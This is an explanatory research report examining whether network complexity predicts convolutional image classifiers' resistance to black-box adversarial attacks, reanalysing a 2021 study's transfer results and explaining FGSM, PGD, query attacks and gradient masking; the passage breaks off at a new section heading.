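# Does architectural complexity predict how well convolutional networks resist black-box adversarial attacks?

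## The question and the terms it needs

Some image classifiers withstand deliberately altered pictures better than others, even when the attacker cannot see inside the classifier. The question is whether a network's complexity, measured by either the variety of its operations or the number of its trained weights, predicts how well it resists such attacks.

Devaguptapu, Agarwal and colleagues (2020), in *On Adversarial Robustness*, proposed that architectural complexity does predict how well convolutional networks resist black-box adversarial attacks. Their hypothesis covers two quantities, and a designer can easily raise one while lowering the other, as simple arithmetic on the parts of a network shows.

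### What a convolutional network computes

A computer represents a colour picture as three grids of numbers, called channels, one each for red, green and blue. A convolutional network processes these channels in a series of steps and produces one score for each class, such as "cat" or "lorry". The class with the highest score is the prediction.

The commonest step is the convolution. Dumoulin and Visin (2016), in *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning*, describe it as a small block of weights, the kernel, sliding across the input. At each position the computer multiplies every weight by the number beneath it and adds up the products, and the sum becomes one number of the output. The same weights serve at every position. With several input channels the kernel has a separate slice for each, and each output channel has a kernel of its own. Howard, Zhu and colleagues (2017), in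 *MobileNets*, write the whole operation as

$$G_{k,l,n}=\sum_{i,j,m}K_{i,j,m,n}\,F_{k+i-1,\;l+j-1,\;m}$$

where F is the input, G the output and K the weights; i and j run over the kernel's rows and columns, m over the input channels, and n picks out one output channel. Between convolutions sits a simple non-linear function, usually one that turns negative numbers into zero. Training consists of adjusting the weights until the scores fit a large set of labelled pictures.

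The parameter count is the number of these trained weights. A 3×3 convolution with 64 input and 64 output channels has 3 × 3 × 64 × 64 = 36,864 of them, regardless of the image's size.

A depthwise separable convolution does nearly the same job in two stages. The first stage applies one 3×3 filter to each channel separately, which takes 3 × 3 × 64 = 576 weights. The second mixes the channels at each pixel with a 1×1 convolution, which takes 64 × 64 = 4,096. The total is 4,672, about an eighth of what the ordinary convolution uses. When Howard and colleagues replaced ordinary convolutions with separable ones throughout a network, its parameter count fell from 29.3 million to 4.2 million, but its accuracy on ImageNet, a large set of photographs in 1,000 classes, fell only from 71.7% to 70.6%.

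A dilated convolution spreads the kernel's weights apart so that they cover a wider area. In one dimension, in the notation of *Parallel Grid Pooling for Data Augmentation* (2018),

$$y[i]=\sum_{l=1}^{L}x[i+rl]\,u[l]$$

where u is the kernel, L its length and r the dilation rate. At r = 1 this is an ordinary convolution. At r = 2 a 3×3 kernel spans a 5×5 patch of the picture, and it still has nine weights per pair of channels.

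The remaining operations have no weights. Max pooling slides a window across each channel and outputs the largest number at each position, while average pooling outputs the mean. A skip connection carries its input forward unchanged. In *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015), it runs alongside a group of ordinary layers, and its input x is added to their output F(x) to give y = F(x) + x.

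In a network built entirely from separable convolutions of the size above, replacing one of them with max pooling raises the number of operation types from one to two and removes 4,672 weights. Replacing it with an ordinary convolution also raises the number of types to two, but adds 32,192 weights. If either altered network were more robust than the original, we could not tell from that comparison alone whether the cause was the added variety, the change in size, or the particular operation introduced.

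### Cells, and how to count operation types

Designers often build large networks by repeating a cell, a small graph whose connections are operations. Neural architecture search (NAS) automates the choice of operations and connections, usually within a cell because a whole network offers too many choices.

The most important cell for this report comes from *DARTS* (Liu, Simonyan and Yang, 2018), a NAS method whose set of possible designs many later studies borrowed. The cell has seven nodes, each holding a stack of channels. Two are input nodes, which hold the outputs of the two preceding cells. Four are intermediate nodes, each of which takes two earlier nodes, applies one operation to each, and adds the results. The last node concatenates the channels of the four intermediate nodes. A finished cell therefore contains eight operations. Each is a 3×3 or 5×5 separable convolution, a 3×3 or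 5×5 dilated separable convolution, 3×3 max pooling, 3×3 average pooling or a skip connection. The search also includes a "zero" option, meaning no connection, which does not appear in the finished cell.

Liu and colleagues stacked 20 cells to build a classifier for CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32×32-pixel pictures in ten classes. Most were "normal" cells, which preserve the height and width of the channels. The other two, placed one third and two thirds of the way through the network, were "reduction" cells, whose first operations move in steps of two pixels and so halve the height and width. All normal cells share one design and both reduction cells share another, but each cell trains its own weights. The network had 3.3 million parameters. They calculate that the menu allows about a billion designs for one cell, and so about 10¹⁸ for the pair.

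Their search starts with every possible connection as a weighted mixture of all the candidate operations, rather than testing each possibility separately. Gradient descent, the same stepwise procedure that trains the network's weights, then shifts the mixture towards whatever lowers the error on held-back pictures. At the end, each intermediate node keeps its two strongest connections. Nothing in this procedure rewards variety or robustness.

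Operation diversity is the number of distinct operation types in a cell or network. Devaguptapu and colleagues count five separable convolutions, two skip connections and one dilated convolution in the normal cell that DARTS found. These eight operations are of three types, so the cell's operation diversity is 3 out of a maximum of 5.

The measure is rough, partly because it depends on how operations are classified. Liu and colleagues treat the 3×3 and 5×5 versions of a convolution as different operations, so they have seven types where Devaguptapu and colleagues have five. A cell with both sizes of separable convolution therefore has one more type under Liu and colleagues' classification. The count also ignores proportions, so a cell with seven separable convolutions and one skip connection scores the same as a cell with four of each.

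### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, on purpose, so that a classifier gets it wrong. Write x for the original picture, y for its correct class and f_k for the network's score for class k. Then, in the definition that Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, use, a picture x̂ is adversarial if

$$\arg\max_k f_k(\hat{x})\neq y,\qquad \|\hat{x}-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon$$

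and x̂ is still a valid picture. The double bars with the ∞ sign denote the largest change to any single pixel value, and ε is the perturbation budget. A common choice is 8/255. Pixel values usually run from 0 to 255, so each may move by at most eight steps, which a person would hardly notice.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) offers an explanation for why such small changes can fool a classifier. Suppose a classifier multiplies each of n input numbers by a weight and adds up the results, and the weights have an average absolute value of m. An attacker who changes every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign raises the total by εmn. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers, so ε = 8/255 raises the total by about 96m, even though each number changes by only about 3% of its range. Real networks are not linear, but Goodfellow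 and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough for the same attack to work.

Their attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), puts the gradient in place of the weights:

$$\hat{x}=x+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big)$$

Here θ stands for the network's weights and L for its loss, a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. The gradient ∇ₓL gives the direction in which a small change to each pixel value raises the loss. FGSM takes a single step, moving every pixel value by the full budget in that direction.

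Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard test:

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\Big(x^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{t},y)\big)\Big)$$

The step size is α, and Π moves any pixel value outside the budget back to its edge. Devaguptapu and colleagues ran ten steps of 2/255 within a budget of 8/255, so a value that moved in the same direction every time would reach the limit after four steps. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several pictures and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They took this as evidence that PGD is about as strong as a gradient attack can be.

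### Attacking a network from outside

Both formulas require the network's gradients, and hence its weights. If the attacker has these for the network under attack, called the target model, the attack is white-box. A black-box attack doesn't use the target model's weights or gradients, and there are two quite different ways to carry one out.

In a transfer attack, the attacker trains or downloads a second network, called the source model, for the same task as the target model. The attacker has full access to the source model and runs FGSM or PGD on it to produce altered images. The attacker then feeds these images to the target model without further changes and counts its errors.

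An attacker who lacks training data can still build a source model. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) started with a small set of pictures and used the target model to label them. They trained a source model on those labels, made new pictures by shifting the old ones in directions that changed the source model's output, and repeated the process with the new pictures. A network hosted by the company MetaMind misclassified 84.24% of the adversarial examples they made this way. They attributed this to a correlation between the two networks' gradients, which means that a change to a picture that raises one network's loss tends to raise the other's. They also found that the type, number and size of the source model's layers made relatively little difference. This finding about the source model does not test the hypothesis about complexity,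 which concerns the target model.

A transfer result therefore depends on both the source and the target network. A target model can look robust because the source model produced weak adversarial examples, or because the two models' gradients happen to point in different directions, and it can look fragile because it closely resembles the source. A fair ranking of target models requires adversarial examples from more than one source model.

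A query attack needs no second network. The attacker changes the picture, reads the target model's output, and uses it to decide whether to keep the change. In the Square Attack of Andriushchenko and colleagues, the attacker first covers the picture with vertical stripes, one pixel wide, whose colour values lie at plus or minus ε from the original. In each round, the attacker picks a square at a random position, sets each colour channel inside it to plus or minus ε from the original, and queries the network. The attacker keeps the change only if it shrinks the margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest score among the other classes. The squares get smaller on a fixed schedule, and the attack ends when the margin turns negative or the queries run out.

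With ε = 0.05, the attack needed only 73 queries on average, and a median of 11, against ResNet-50, a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet. The averages for two other networks, VGG-16 and Inception v3, were 31 and 197, so the number of queries is itself a measure of resistance. The attacker here sees the network's scores. Some query attacks use only the predicted class, which is harder.

Query attacks of this kind use no gradients, so they also detect a failure that PGD can miss: gradient masking, in which misleading gradients make a network look more robust than it is. Andriushchenko and colleagues found an example in a network for handwritten digits, with perturbations measured by Euclidean length. PGD with 100 restarts left 36.0% of the pictures correctly classified, while the Square Attack left only 2.4%, despite having less access to the network.

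### Measuring resistance

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test pictures that a network classifies correctly. Adversarial accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly after the attack. The attack success rate looks at the same event from the attacker's side, but over a different denominator: *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) defines it over only those pictures that the network classified correctly beforehand. With that definition, and an attack on those same pictures,

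adversarial accuracy = clean accuracy × (1 − attack success rate).

The two measures can rank networks differently. Suppose network A has a clean accuracy of 95% and the attack succeeds on 50% of the pictures it classifies correctly, while network B has a clean accuracy of 80% and the attack succeeds on 45%. A has the higher adversarial accuracy, 47.5% against 44%, but B has the lower attack success rate. For transfer attacks, *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) uses a third measure, the share of adversarial examples made on the source model that the target model also misclassifies.

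Minimum distortion measures the smallest change that makes the network err, without a fixed budget. A larger value means a more robust network. No attack is guaranteed to find the true minimum, so the distance it returns is only an upper bound, as *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) notes. A weak attack therefore makes the network look more robust than it is. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends measuring distortion for attacks without a budget, since their success rate should always be 100%. It also advises plotting accuracy against perturbation size.

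Each of these accuracies needs to be compared with chance level, the accuracy of random guessing. On CIFAR-10, which has ten equally common classes, chance level is 10%. A network that always output "cat" would also score 10%, attacked or not, so an adversarial accuracy of 10% is no evidence of resistance. A strong attack can push accuracy well below 10% because it steers the network towards wrong answers rather than random ones.

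### What "predicts" would have to mean

For complexity to predict robustness, networks with more operation types or more parameters should tend to have higher adversarial accuracy under the same black-box attack, across many networks. Kendall's rank correlation is one way to measure this tendency. It is the share of network pairs in which the more complex network is more robust, minus the share in which it is less robust. A value of 1 means the two rankings agree perfectly, and 0 means there is no overall tendency either way. If there are no ties, 0.2 means the more complex network is more robust in 60% of pairs, which is a real tendency but a poor guide to choosing between two particular networks.

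The association must also hold among networks trained the same way. Existing networks differ in training data, in training time, and sometimes in whether they underwent adversarial training, which builds resistance directly by training on adversarial examples. In *Neural Architecture Design and Robustness*, Jung, Lukasik and Keuper (2023) removed most of these differences by evaluating 6,466 small networks trained under one scheme. Among networks with the same parameter count, mean adversarial accuracy still ranged from 20% to 41%. Parameter count cannot explain that range, and whether operation diversity can is a separate question.

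The networks being compared must also have equal clean accuracy, or the comparison must adjust for the difference. A larger network may classify more images correctly before an attack, and so still classify more correctly after an attack that succeeds at the same rate. Each of the two predictors must also predict resistance when the other is held fixed, for the reason given in the earlier example of swapping a convolution for a pooling.

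Even an association that passed all these tests would not establish causation. Suppose max pooling makes networks harder to attack, and cells with more varied operations usually contain it. Operation diversity would then predict robustness quite well, but a designer who increased diversity without adding max pooling would gain no robustness.

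## The 2021 study that proposed the hypothesis

Devaguptapu and colleagues posted their paper in 2020 and presented it in 2021 at a workshop of ICCV, a computer-vision conference. Most of it concerns white-box attacks. They asked whether networks found by NAS resist such attacks better or worse than hand-designed networks when none has had adversarial training. The hypothesis about complexity comes from two passages in the supplement. In one, they suggest that a varied set of operations may explain why some cells resist attack better than others. In the other, they present a table of transfer attacks and conclude that complexity, "in terms of operations or parameters", plays a major role.

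### White-box results on CIFAR-10

Five of the ten CIFAR-10 networks are hand-designed. VGG-16 is a plain stack of 3×3 convolutions and max pooling that ends in fully connected layers, in which every output depends on every input. The two ResNets add skip connections, and in the two DenseNets each layer receives the outputs of all earlier layers in its block. The other five come from NAS: DARTS, its descendants P-DARTS and PC-DARTS, NSGA-Net (which evolves its designs) and ProxylessNAS. For each network, Devaguptapu and colleagues either used the original authors' trained weights or trained it until it matched the published accuracy, so the ten were not all trained the same way.

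They attacked each network with FGSM, F-FGSM (FGSM's single step from a random starting point), PGD, and AutoPGD, a version of PGD that sets its step size automatically. They restarted AutoPGD ten times and used a budget of 8/255 for every attack. The table gives the accuracies in per cent.

| Network | Clean | FGSM | F-FGSM | PGD | AutoPGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 93.48 | 52.43 | 48.33 | 24.27 | 23.13 |
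| ResNet-50 | 94.38 | 50.05 | 45.78 | 23.45 | 22.35 |
| DenseNet-121 | 94.76 | 50.94 | 47.14 | 24.06 | 22.66 |
| DenseNet-169 | 94.74 | 53.53 | 49.47 | 26.21 | 24.35 |
| VGG-16 | 94.07 | 52.42 | 46.16 | 20.03 | 18.63 |
| DARTS | 97.03 | 58.53 | 45.03 | 7.09 | 6.10 |
| P-DARTS | 97.12 | 58.67 | 47.62 | 9.31 | 7.98 |
| NSGA-Net | 96.94 | 66.08 | 56.16 | 11.10 | 9.82 |
| ProxylessNAS | 97.92 | 51.73 | 58.38 | 3.22 | 4.24 |
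| PC-DARTS | 97.05 | 60.55 | 48.65 | 9.84 | 8.36 |

Under FGSM the searched networks do better than the hand-designed ones, averaging 59% against 52%. Under PGD they do worse, with 8% against 24%. The PGD results are the better measure of robustness, because FGSM takes a single step, which fails wherever the gradient at the original picture poorly predicts the loss a few pixel values away. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* warns against relying on FGSM alone for this reason. The searched networks therefore probably do better under FGSM because their loss is more curved, and PGD can follow that curve by taking several steps.

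The same reversal appears on CIFAR-100, but results are more mixed on two harder datasets. On Flowers-102, VGG-16 has the highest accuracy under PGD (27.6%), and DARTS comes second (19.3%), ahead of all the ResNets and DenseNets. On ImageNet, where the study counts a picture as correct if the right class is among the network's top five, VGG-16 comes last (1.6%), and ProxylessNAS (6.5%) beats ResNet-50 (4.7%). Devaguptapu and colleagues conclude that hand-designed networks resist PGD better at every scale of dataset, which is true of the best network in each group but not of the groups as a whole. Because VGG-16 comes first on Flowers-102 and last on ImageNet, no property of its design alone could predict its rank on both.

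### Parameter count within families

Earlier work, including that of Mądry and colleagues, had found that larger networks of the same family tend to be more robust. Devaguptapu and colleagues checked this on ImageNet with five families, including EfficientNet and DenseNAS. The EfficientNets, B0 to B7, are scaled-up versions of one design. DenseNAS is a NAS method that uses one set of operations for the networks named A to Large and another for those named R1 to R3.

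| Family, smallest to largest | Parameters (millions) | PGD accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet B0–B7 | 5.3, 7.8, 9.1, 12.2, 19.3, 30.4, 43.0, 66.4 | 8.1, 5.5, 11.4, 13.4, 17.0, 9.4, 11.7, 11.2 |
| DenseNAS A, B, C, Large | 4.8, 5.6, 6.1, 6.5 | 1.8, 2.1, 2.3, 3.0 |
| DenseNAS R1, R2, R3 | 11.1, 19.5, 24.7 | 2.0, 3.2, 4.3 |
| ResNet-18, ResNet-50 | 11.7, 25.6 | 2.4, 4.7 |
| DenseNet-121, DenseNet-169 | 8.0, 14.2 | 6.9, 10.5 |

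In four of the five families, robustness rises at every step, though two of these families contain only two networks. Clean accuracy also rises at every step. Among the EfficientNets, PGD accuracy dips at B1, climbs to 17.0% at 19 million parameters, and then drops. Devaguptapu and colleagues infer that extra parameters stop helping at around 20 to 25 million.

That threshold rests on three EfficientNets, B5, B6 and B7, because no other family has a network with more than 26 million parameters. DenseNAS-R3 and ResNet-50 come close to that size, and each is the most robust network in its family. The three large EfficientNets also had lower clean accuracy, between 91.0% and 91.9% compared with 93.0% for B3, which is odd because EfficientNets are meant to improve with size. Devaguptapu and colleagues point to a likely reason, which is that EfficientNet's designers gave each variant its own image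 size, whereas in this study the parameters grew "alone". If the large variants received smaller images than they were designed for, the drop reflects image size and is not evidence of a limit to the benefit of adding parameters.

Pooling all 19 networks gives a fairer test of whether parameter count predicts robustness. The larger network has the higher PGD accuracy in 121 of the 171 pairs, a Kendall correlation of 0.42. This is the study's best support for the parameter half of the hypothesis, but it comes from a white-box attack and the relationship is loose. EfficientNet-B0 is nearly twice as robust as ResNet-50 with a fifth of the parameters, so a network's family matters more than its size.

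The study also introduces a score that charges networks for their size. It takes the harmonic mean of clean accuracy C and PGD accuracy A, and multiplies it by the ratio of the parameter count of the family's baseline network, p_b, to that of the network in question, p_i:

$$\text{PP-HRS}=\frac{2CA}{C+A}\cdot\frac{p_b}{p_i}$$

ResNet-50 has a lower score (4.08) than ResNet-18 (4.69), even though its PGD accuracy is almost twice as high, because it has more than twice the parameters. The score may help someone who pays for computing time, but it doesn't measure robustness, so a low score isn't evidence that larger networks are no more robust.

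### Random cells and the case for diversity

The diversity half of the hypothesis came from a different question, which was whether the searched networks did badly under PGD because of the available operations or because of the search. Devaguptapu and colleagues built random cells from the DARTS operations, stacked 20 of them as usual, trained the resulting network in the standard way, and repeated this four times. The random networks reached 14.47 ± 4.70% PGD accuracy, while the searched DARTS cell reached 7.09%.

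The margin is somewhat uncertain. If the ± is a standard deviation, four draws give a 95% confidence interval for the mean of about 7.0% to 21.9%. That range includes P-DARTS (9.31%), PC-DARTS (9.84%) and, barely, DARTS. Devaguptapu and colleagues also note the high variance and advise against relying on random cells for robustness.

They then built ensembles, each made of three or five small random networks with 20 cells in total, and combined the members' outputs with a small trained layer. The ensembles reached 21.68 ± 0.35%, nearly 12 points above PC-DARTS. Each member trained for 40 to 480 epochs (passes through the training data), in proportion to its number of cells, whereas an ordinary 20-cell network trains for 600. The ensembles therefore differ from searched networks in their cells, number of separate networks and length of training, so their result cannot be attributed to varied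 operations alone.

The random networks also had fewer parameters than DARTS, 2.73 million on average against 3.35 million, so the part of the hypothesis about parameter count predicts the wrong winner in this experiment. Their clean accuracy was lower too, 95.57% against 97.03%, and throughout the CIFAR-10 results lower clean accuracy goes with higher PGD accuracy. The five hand-designed networks average 94.3% clean and 23.6% under PGD, and the five searched ones 97.2% and 8.1%. A straight line between those two points gives about 17% under PGD at the random networks' clean accuracy, and they scored a little less than that. By this rough estimate, the random networks are no more robust than expected from their clean accuracy, so there is no extra robustness to attribute to the variety of their cells.

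A count of operations suggested variety as the explanation. Devaguptapu and colleagues list how often each of the five types occurs in the three searched designs and in three random ones, R1 to R3. The table below adds a last column with the number of different types that occur across the network's two cells.

| Design | Types in normal cell | Types in reduction cell | Types in the network |
|---|---|---|---|
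| DARTS | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| P-DARTS | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| PC-DARTS | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| R1, R2, R3 (each) | 5 | 5 | 5 |

(The study gives a total of 3 for the P-DARTS reduction cell, but the row lists max pooling, average pooling, separable convolutions and dilated convolutions, which makes four.) The random designs are clearly more varied within each cell. Most of the difference disappears over the whole network, because P-DARTS and PC-DARTS both use all five types somewhere. A hypothesis about diversity therefore has to specify whether it counts types per cell or over the whole network, and only the per-cell count separates these networks.

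R1 to R3 also come from the 16 small networks that made up the four ensembles, not from the networks that scored 14.47%. Devaguptapu and colleagues report that other choices among the 16 looked similar, but they give no operation counts for the four 20-cell random networks whose robustness the diversity is meant to explain.

How varied should a random cell be? It has eight operations. If each is an independent draw from the seven on the DARTS menu, a separable convolution turns up with probability 2/7, because the menu has two sizes of it. The same goes for a dilated convolution, and each of the other three types has probability 1/7. The expected number of types is then

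$$2\left[1-\left(\tfrac{5}{7}\right)^{8}\right]+3\left[1-\left(\tfrac{6}{7}\right)^{8}\right]\approx 1.86+2.13=3.99$$

A typical random cell has four of the five types. The searched normal cells average 3.3, so the real gap is probably less than one type. A random cell contains all five types about 24% of the time, and the chance that all six cells of R1 to R3 would do so is about 1 in 4,600. Either the sampling procedure favoured varied cells, or these three networks are more varied than most random networks and exaggerate the contrast.

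Even if the contrast were typical, variety would not be the only possible explanation. The random normal cells contain one or two separable convolutions each, while the searched ones contain four or five. Every random normal cell also has a max pooling operation, and no searched one does. Having fewer separable convolutions or some max pooling would fit the three random designs as well as having more types of operation does, and a designer would make different choices depending on which explanation was right.

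### The transfer table

All of this evidence comes from attacks with full access to the target. The only black-box results are in the last table of the supplement. Devaguptapu and colleagues made adversarial examples on four source models and tried them on all ten networks. The table below reproduces the networks' adversarial accuracies in per cent. It also lists parameter counts in millions, which come from the study for the three DARTS-type networks, from widely used CIFAR-10 versions for the hand-designed networks, and from the published figure for ProxylessNAS. The study gives no parameter count for NSGA-Net.

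| Target | Parameters | Source: ResNet-18 | Source: DenseNet-169 | Source: DARTS | Source: NSGA-Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 134.3 | 13.96 | 13.64 | 13.85 | 13.94 |
| ProxylessNAS | 5.7 | 11.97 | 11.89 | 11.95 | 11.97 |
| DenseNet-121 | 7.0 | 11.69 | 11.67 | 11.66 | 11.66 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.5 | 10.96 | 10.98 | 10.97 | 10.92 |
| DARTS | 3.4 | 10.05 | 10.04 | 10.04 | 10.05 |
| P-DARTS | 3.4 | 9.95 | 9.98 | 10.07 | 10.11 |
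| NSGA-Net | not given | 9.85 | 9.86 | 9.90 | 9.88 |
| DenseNet-169 | 12.5 | 9.74 | 9.71 | 9.74 | 9.71 |
| ResNet-18 | 11.2 | 9.59 | 9.51 | 9.59 | 9.60 |
| PC-DARTS | 3.6 | 7.96 | 8.02 | 8.10 | 7.94 |

Devaguptapu and colleagues read the table as showing that hand-designed networks do better on average, and that the networks with the best scores have complex operations (DenseNet, ProxylessNAS) or many parameters (VGG-16).

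The scores range from 7.9% to 14.0%, and guessing would score 10%. With 10,000 test pictures, the sampling error of a score near 10% is about 0.3 points. DARTS, P-DARTS, NSGA-Net, DenseNet-169 and ResNet-18 are all within two sampling errors, or about 0.6 points, of chance. VGG-16 is well above chance and PC-DARTS is well below it, so the networks do differ in some way. But half the entries in the ranking can't be distinguished from guessing, so it is weak evidence about what makes networks resistant.

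The source model makes almost no difference either, with scores varying by at most 0.32 points across each row. This is unexpected for a transfer attack, whose success depends on how well the gradients of the source and target agree. *Stylized Adversarial Defense* (2020) tested two adversarially trained networks and found that replacing an ordinary source model with an adversarially trained one lowered their scores by between 6.7 and 9.0 points. Those networks were far more robust than the ten here, so the sizes of the effects are not directly comparable, but the source should still have some effect.

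### Why the order of the results is a warning sign

ResNet-18 classifies 24.27% of the pictures correctly when the attacker uses ResNet-18's own gradients, but only about 9.6% when the attacker uses another network's gradients. Less access should not make an attacker more successful. An attacker with the target's weights can do everything an outsider can, including making the examples on another network, so the best white-box attack is always at least as strong as the best black-box one.

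If a black-box attack succeeds more often than a white-box one, something is wrong with one of the attacks or with the comparison between them. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) lists this result among five signs of gradient masking. The other four are single-step attacks that beat iterative ones, attacks with no perturbation limit that fail to reach 100% success, random sampling that finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none, and a larger perturbation limit that doesn't increase the attack's success. *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020) calls low accuracy under black-box attack combined with high accuracy under white-box attack a strong indication of gradient masking. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* advises researchers to check that transfer attacks succeed less often than white-box ones and, if they don't, to examine the images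 on which only the black-box attack worked.

Seven of the ten networks fail this check: all five hand-designed ones, NSGA-Net and PC-DARTS. If both sets of attacks used the same budget, these failures also affect the study's main finding. A network's true robustness can be no higher than its lowest accuracy under any attack within that budget. When each network is scored by its lowest accuracy under the PGD, AutoPGD and transfer attacks, the hand-designed networks average 11.1% and the searched ones 7.0%. The gap is about 4 points, down from 15 under PGD alone.

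One possible cause is that the white-box attack, PGD, stopped too early, after ten steps. According to *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, white-box attacks on CIFAR-10 at this perturbation budget generally need up to 100 or 1,000 steps to converge, and the simplest test is to double the number of steps and check whether the attack succeeds on more images. AutoPGD's ten restarts lowered accuracy by at most 1.9 points, but restarts do not replace longer runs. Unintended gradient masking is also possible. A network trained until it is very confident has a loss close to zero on most images, and its gradients may be too small to guide an attack. The networks do pass one of the other tests, since PGD beats FGSM on all ten. The study does not report results for random sampling, larger perturbation budgets or a query attack.

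Either of these would explain why the white-box figures are too high, but neither would explain why the transferred examples work equally well whatever their source. The four table entries that pair a network with itself are especially hard to explain. If ResNet-18 as source and ResNet-18 as target were the same trained network, the "transfer" attack would be the white-box attack, and with the same settings it should leave about 24% accuracy, but the table gives 9.59%. If they were two separately trained copies, examples from one should transfer to the other better than examples from an unrelated design, but NSGA-Net's examples leave ResNet-18 with almost the same accuracy, 9.60%.

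Two explanations could account for the lack of a source effect. The transferred examples may have had a larger budget than 8/255. The supplement doesn't specify the attack or budget for this table, and a large enough change reduces any classifier to guessing. Alternatively, the images may have been processed incorrectly, for instance by giving the targets pixel values in a range they weren't trained on. Each target would then score near 10% wherever the images came from, with small differences between targets. This second explanation closely matches the table, but it is still a guess.

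### What the ranking could support

If the transfer scores do measure resistance, they correlate only weakly with parameter count. Leaving out NSGA-Net, the Kendall correlation between parameter count and average score is 0.22, and about one in four random orderings would produce a correlation at least that high. Adding NSGA-Net gives a correlation between 0.11 and 0.24, depending on where it ranks by size. If both NSGA-Net and VGG-16 are left out, the correlation is zero, because among the remaining eight networks the larger one scores higher in 14 pairs and lower in the other 14. The ordinary linear correlation, which uses the sizes themselves instead of their ranks, is 0.73 but falls to 0.21 without VGG-16.

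VGG-16 may also not have been the largest network. About 120 million of its 134 million parameters are in fully connected layers sized for ImageNet. Many CIFAR-10 versions omit most of these layers and keep the convolutional layers, which have 14.7 million parameters. If the study used one of these versions, ResNet-50 is larger than VGG-16, and the correlation for the nine networks drops to 0.17.

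The scores in the table count against the idea that more diverse operations make a network more resistant. VGG-16 has the highest score, although it is the plainest of the ten designs, with one kind of convolution, one kind of pooling and no skip connections. The three DARTS-type networks allow the cleanest comparison because they draw on the same set of operations and are almost the same size. Of these, PC-DARTS has the most varied normal cell, and its score is the lowest in the table. DenseNet-169 repeats the blocks of DenseNet-121 more times, so it is at least as complex, yet it scores two points lower.

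The hypothesis fits these cases because a network can satisfy it in two ways, with varied operations or with many parameters. VGG-16 satisfies it through its parameters and ProxylessNAS through its operations. If the ranking were reversed, the top three would be PC-DARTS, which has four types of operation in its normal cell; ResNet-18, which has three times as many parameters as any DARTS network; and DenseNet-169, which has dense connections and 12.5 million parameters. The hypothesis would fit these networks at least as well as it fits the actual winners. It could be proved wrong only if it specified how to count operations and how to weigh them against size before anyone saw the scores.

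As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a replication of the transfer table or a reply to it. Devaguptapu and colleagues announced a public release of their code and trained models, and a few short runs with these would settle most of the doubts. Unaltered images put through the same processing should reproduce the clean accuracies, and ResNet-18 should again score 24.27% when attacked with examples made from its own weights.

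## What theory says about size, structure and transfer

A short calculation separates the target model's effect on a transfer attack from the source model's and shows where network complexity could matter.

### Gradient size and gradient alignment

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, assume that the perturbation is small enough to treat the target's loss as linear. Write g for the gradient of the target's loss with respect to the picture, and ĝ for the same gradient in the source model. A small change δ then raises the target's loss by about δ·g, which is each pixel value's change times its entry in g, added up. The attacker doesn't know g, so they choose the δ that most raises the source's loss. If δ may have a Euclidean length of at most ε, the best choice is a step of length ε along ĝ. The target's loss therefore rises by

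$$\Delta\ell\approx\varepsilon\,\frac{\hat g\cdot g}{\|\hat g\|}=\varepsilon\,\|g\|\cos\theta$$

where θ is the angle between the two gradients. The length ‖g‖ is the gradient size, which measures how sensitive the target is. The cosine is the gradient alignment. It is 1 if the gradients point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. A white-box attacker steps along g itself, so the cosine is 1 and the loss rises by ε‖g‖.

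If the limit is instead on the change to each pixel value, the attacker moves every value by ε in the direction of ĝ's sign, as in FGSM. Gradient size is then the sum of the absolute values in g. Alignment is the share of that sum from pixel values where g and ĝ have the same sign, minus the share from those where they have opposite signs. If the signs agree on values that account for 55% of the sum, the alignment is 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.10, and the transfer attack raises the loss by a tenth as much as a white-box attack would.

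Transfer attacks work because networks trained on the same task have similar gradients. If the gradients were unrelated, an attack built on one network would barely affect another, since two random directions in the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 picture typically have a cosine of about 1/√3072, or 0.018, in absolute value.

One target model can be more sensitive than another and still be harder to attack by transfer. The table gives an example with two target models, A and B, a picture with just two pixel values, and a Euclidean budget of 0.5. It lists the rise in each target's loss under a white-box attack and under transfer attacks from two source models, one with gradient (1, 0) and the other with gradient (0, 1).

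| Target | Gradient | Gradient size | White-box | Source (1, 0) | Source (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 3) | 3.16 | 1.58 | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| B | (2, 1) | 2.24 | 1.12 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

A is more sensitive than B, and a white-box attack harms it more. But A's alignment with the source (1, 0) is only 0.32, compared with 0.89 for B, so an attack from that source raises A's loss half as much as B's. With the other source, A's loss rises more than B's, although neither target has changed.

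To first order, complexity can affect the rise in loss only by changing gradient size or gradient alignment. Whether that rise causes a mistake also depends on how low the loss was beforehand. Alignment, unlike gradient size, depends on the source model as well as the target. A target that resists transfer only because it aligns poorly with common source models may therefore lose that protection when the attacker picks a different source. It may also have no protection against a query attack, which needs no source model.

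The linear approximation of the loss does not hold throughout a budget of 8/255. If it did, FGSM would be the best possible attack, but PGD did far more damage than FGSM to all ten of Devaguptapu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks at that budget. At budgets like this, the formula is a guide to which properties matter, but not a reliable estimate of the size of their effects.

### Complexity in the sense of flexibility

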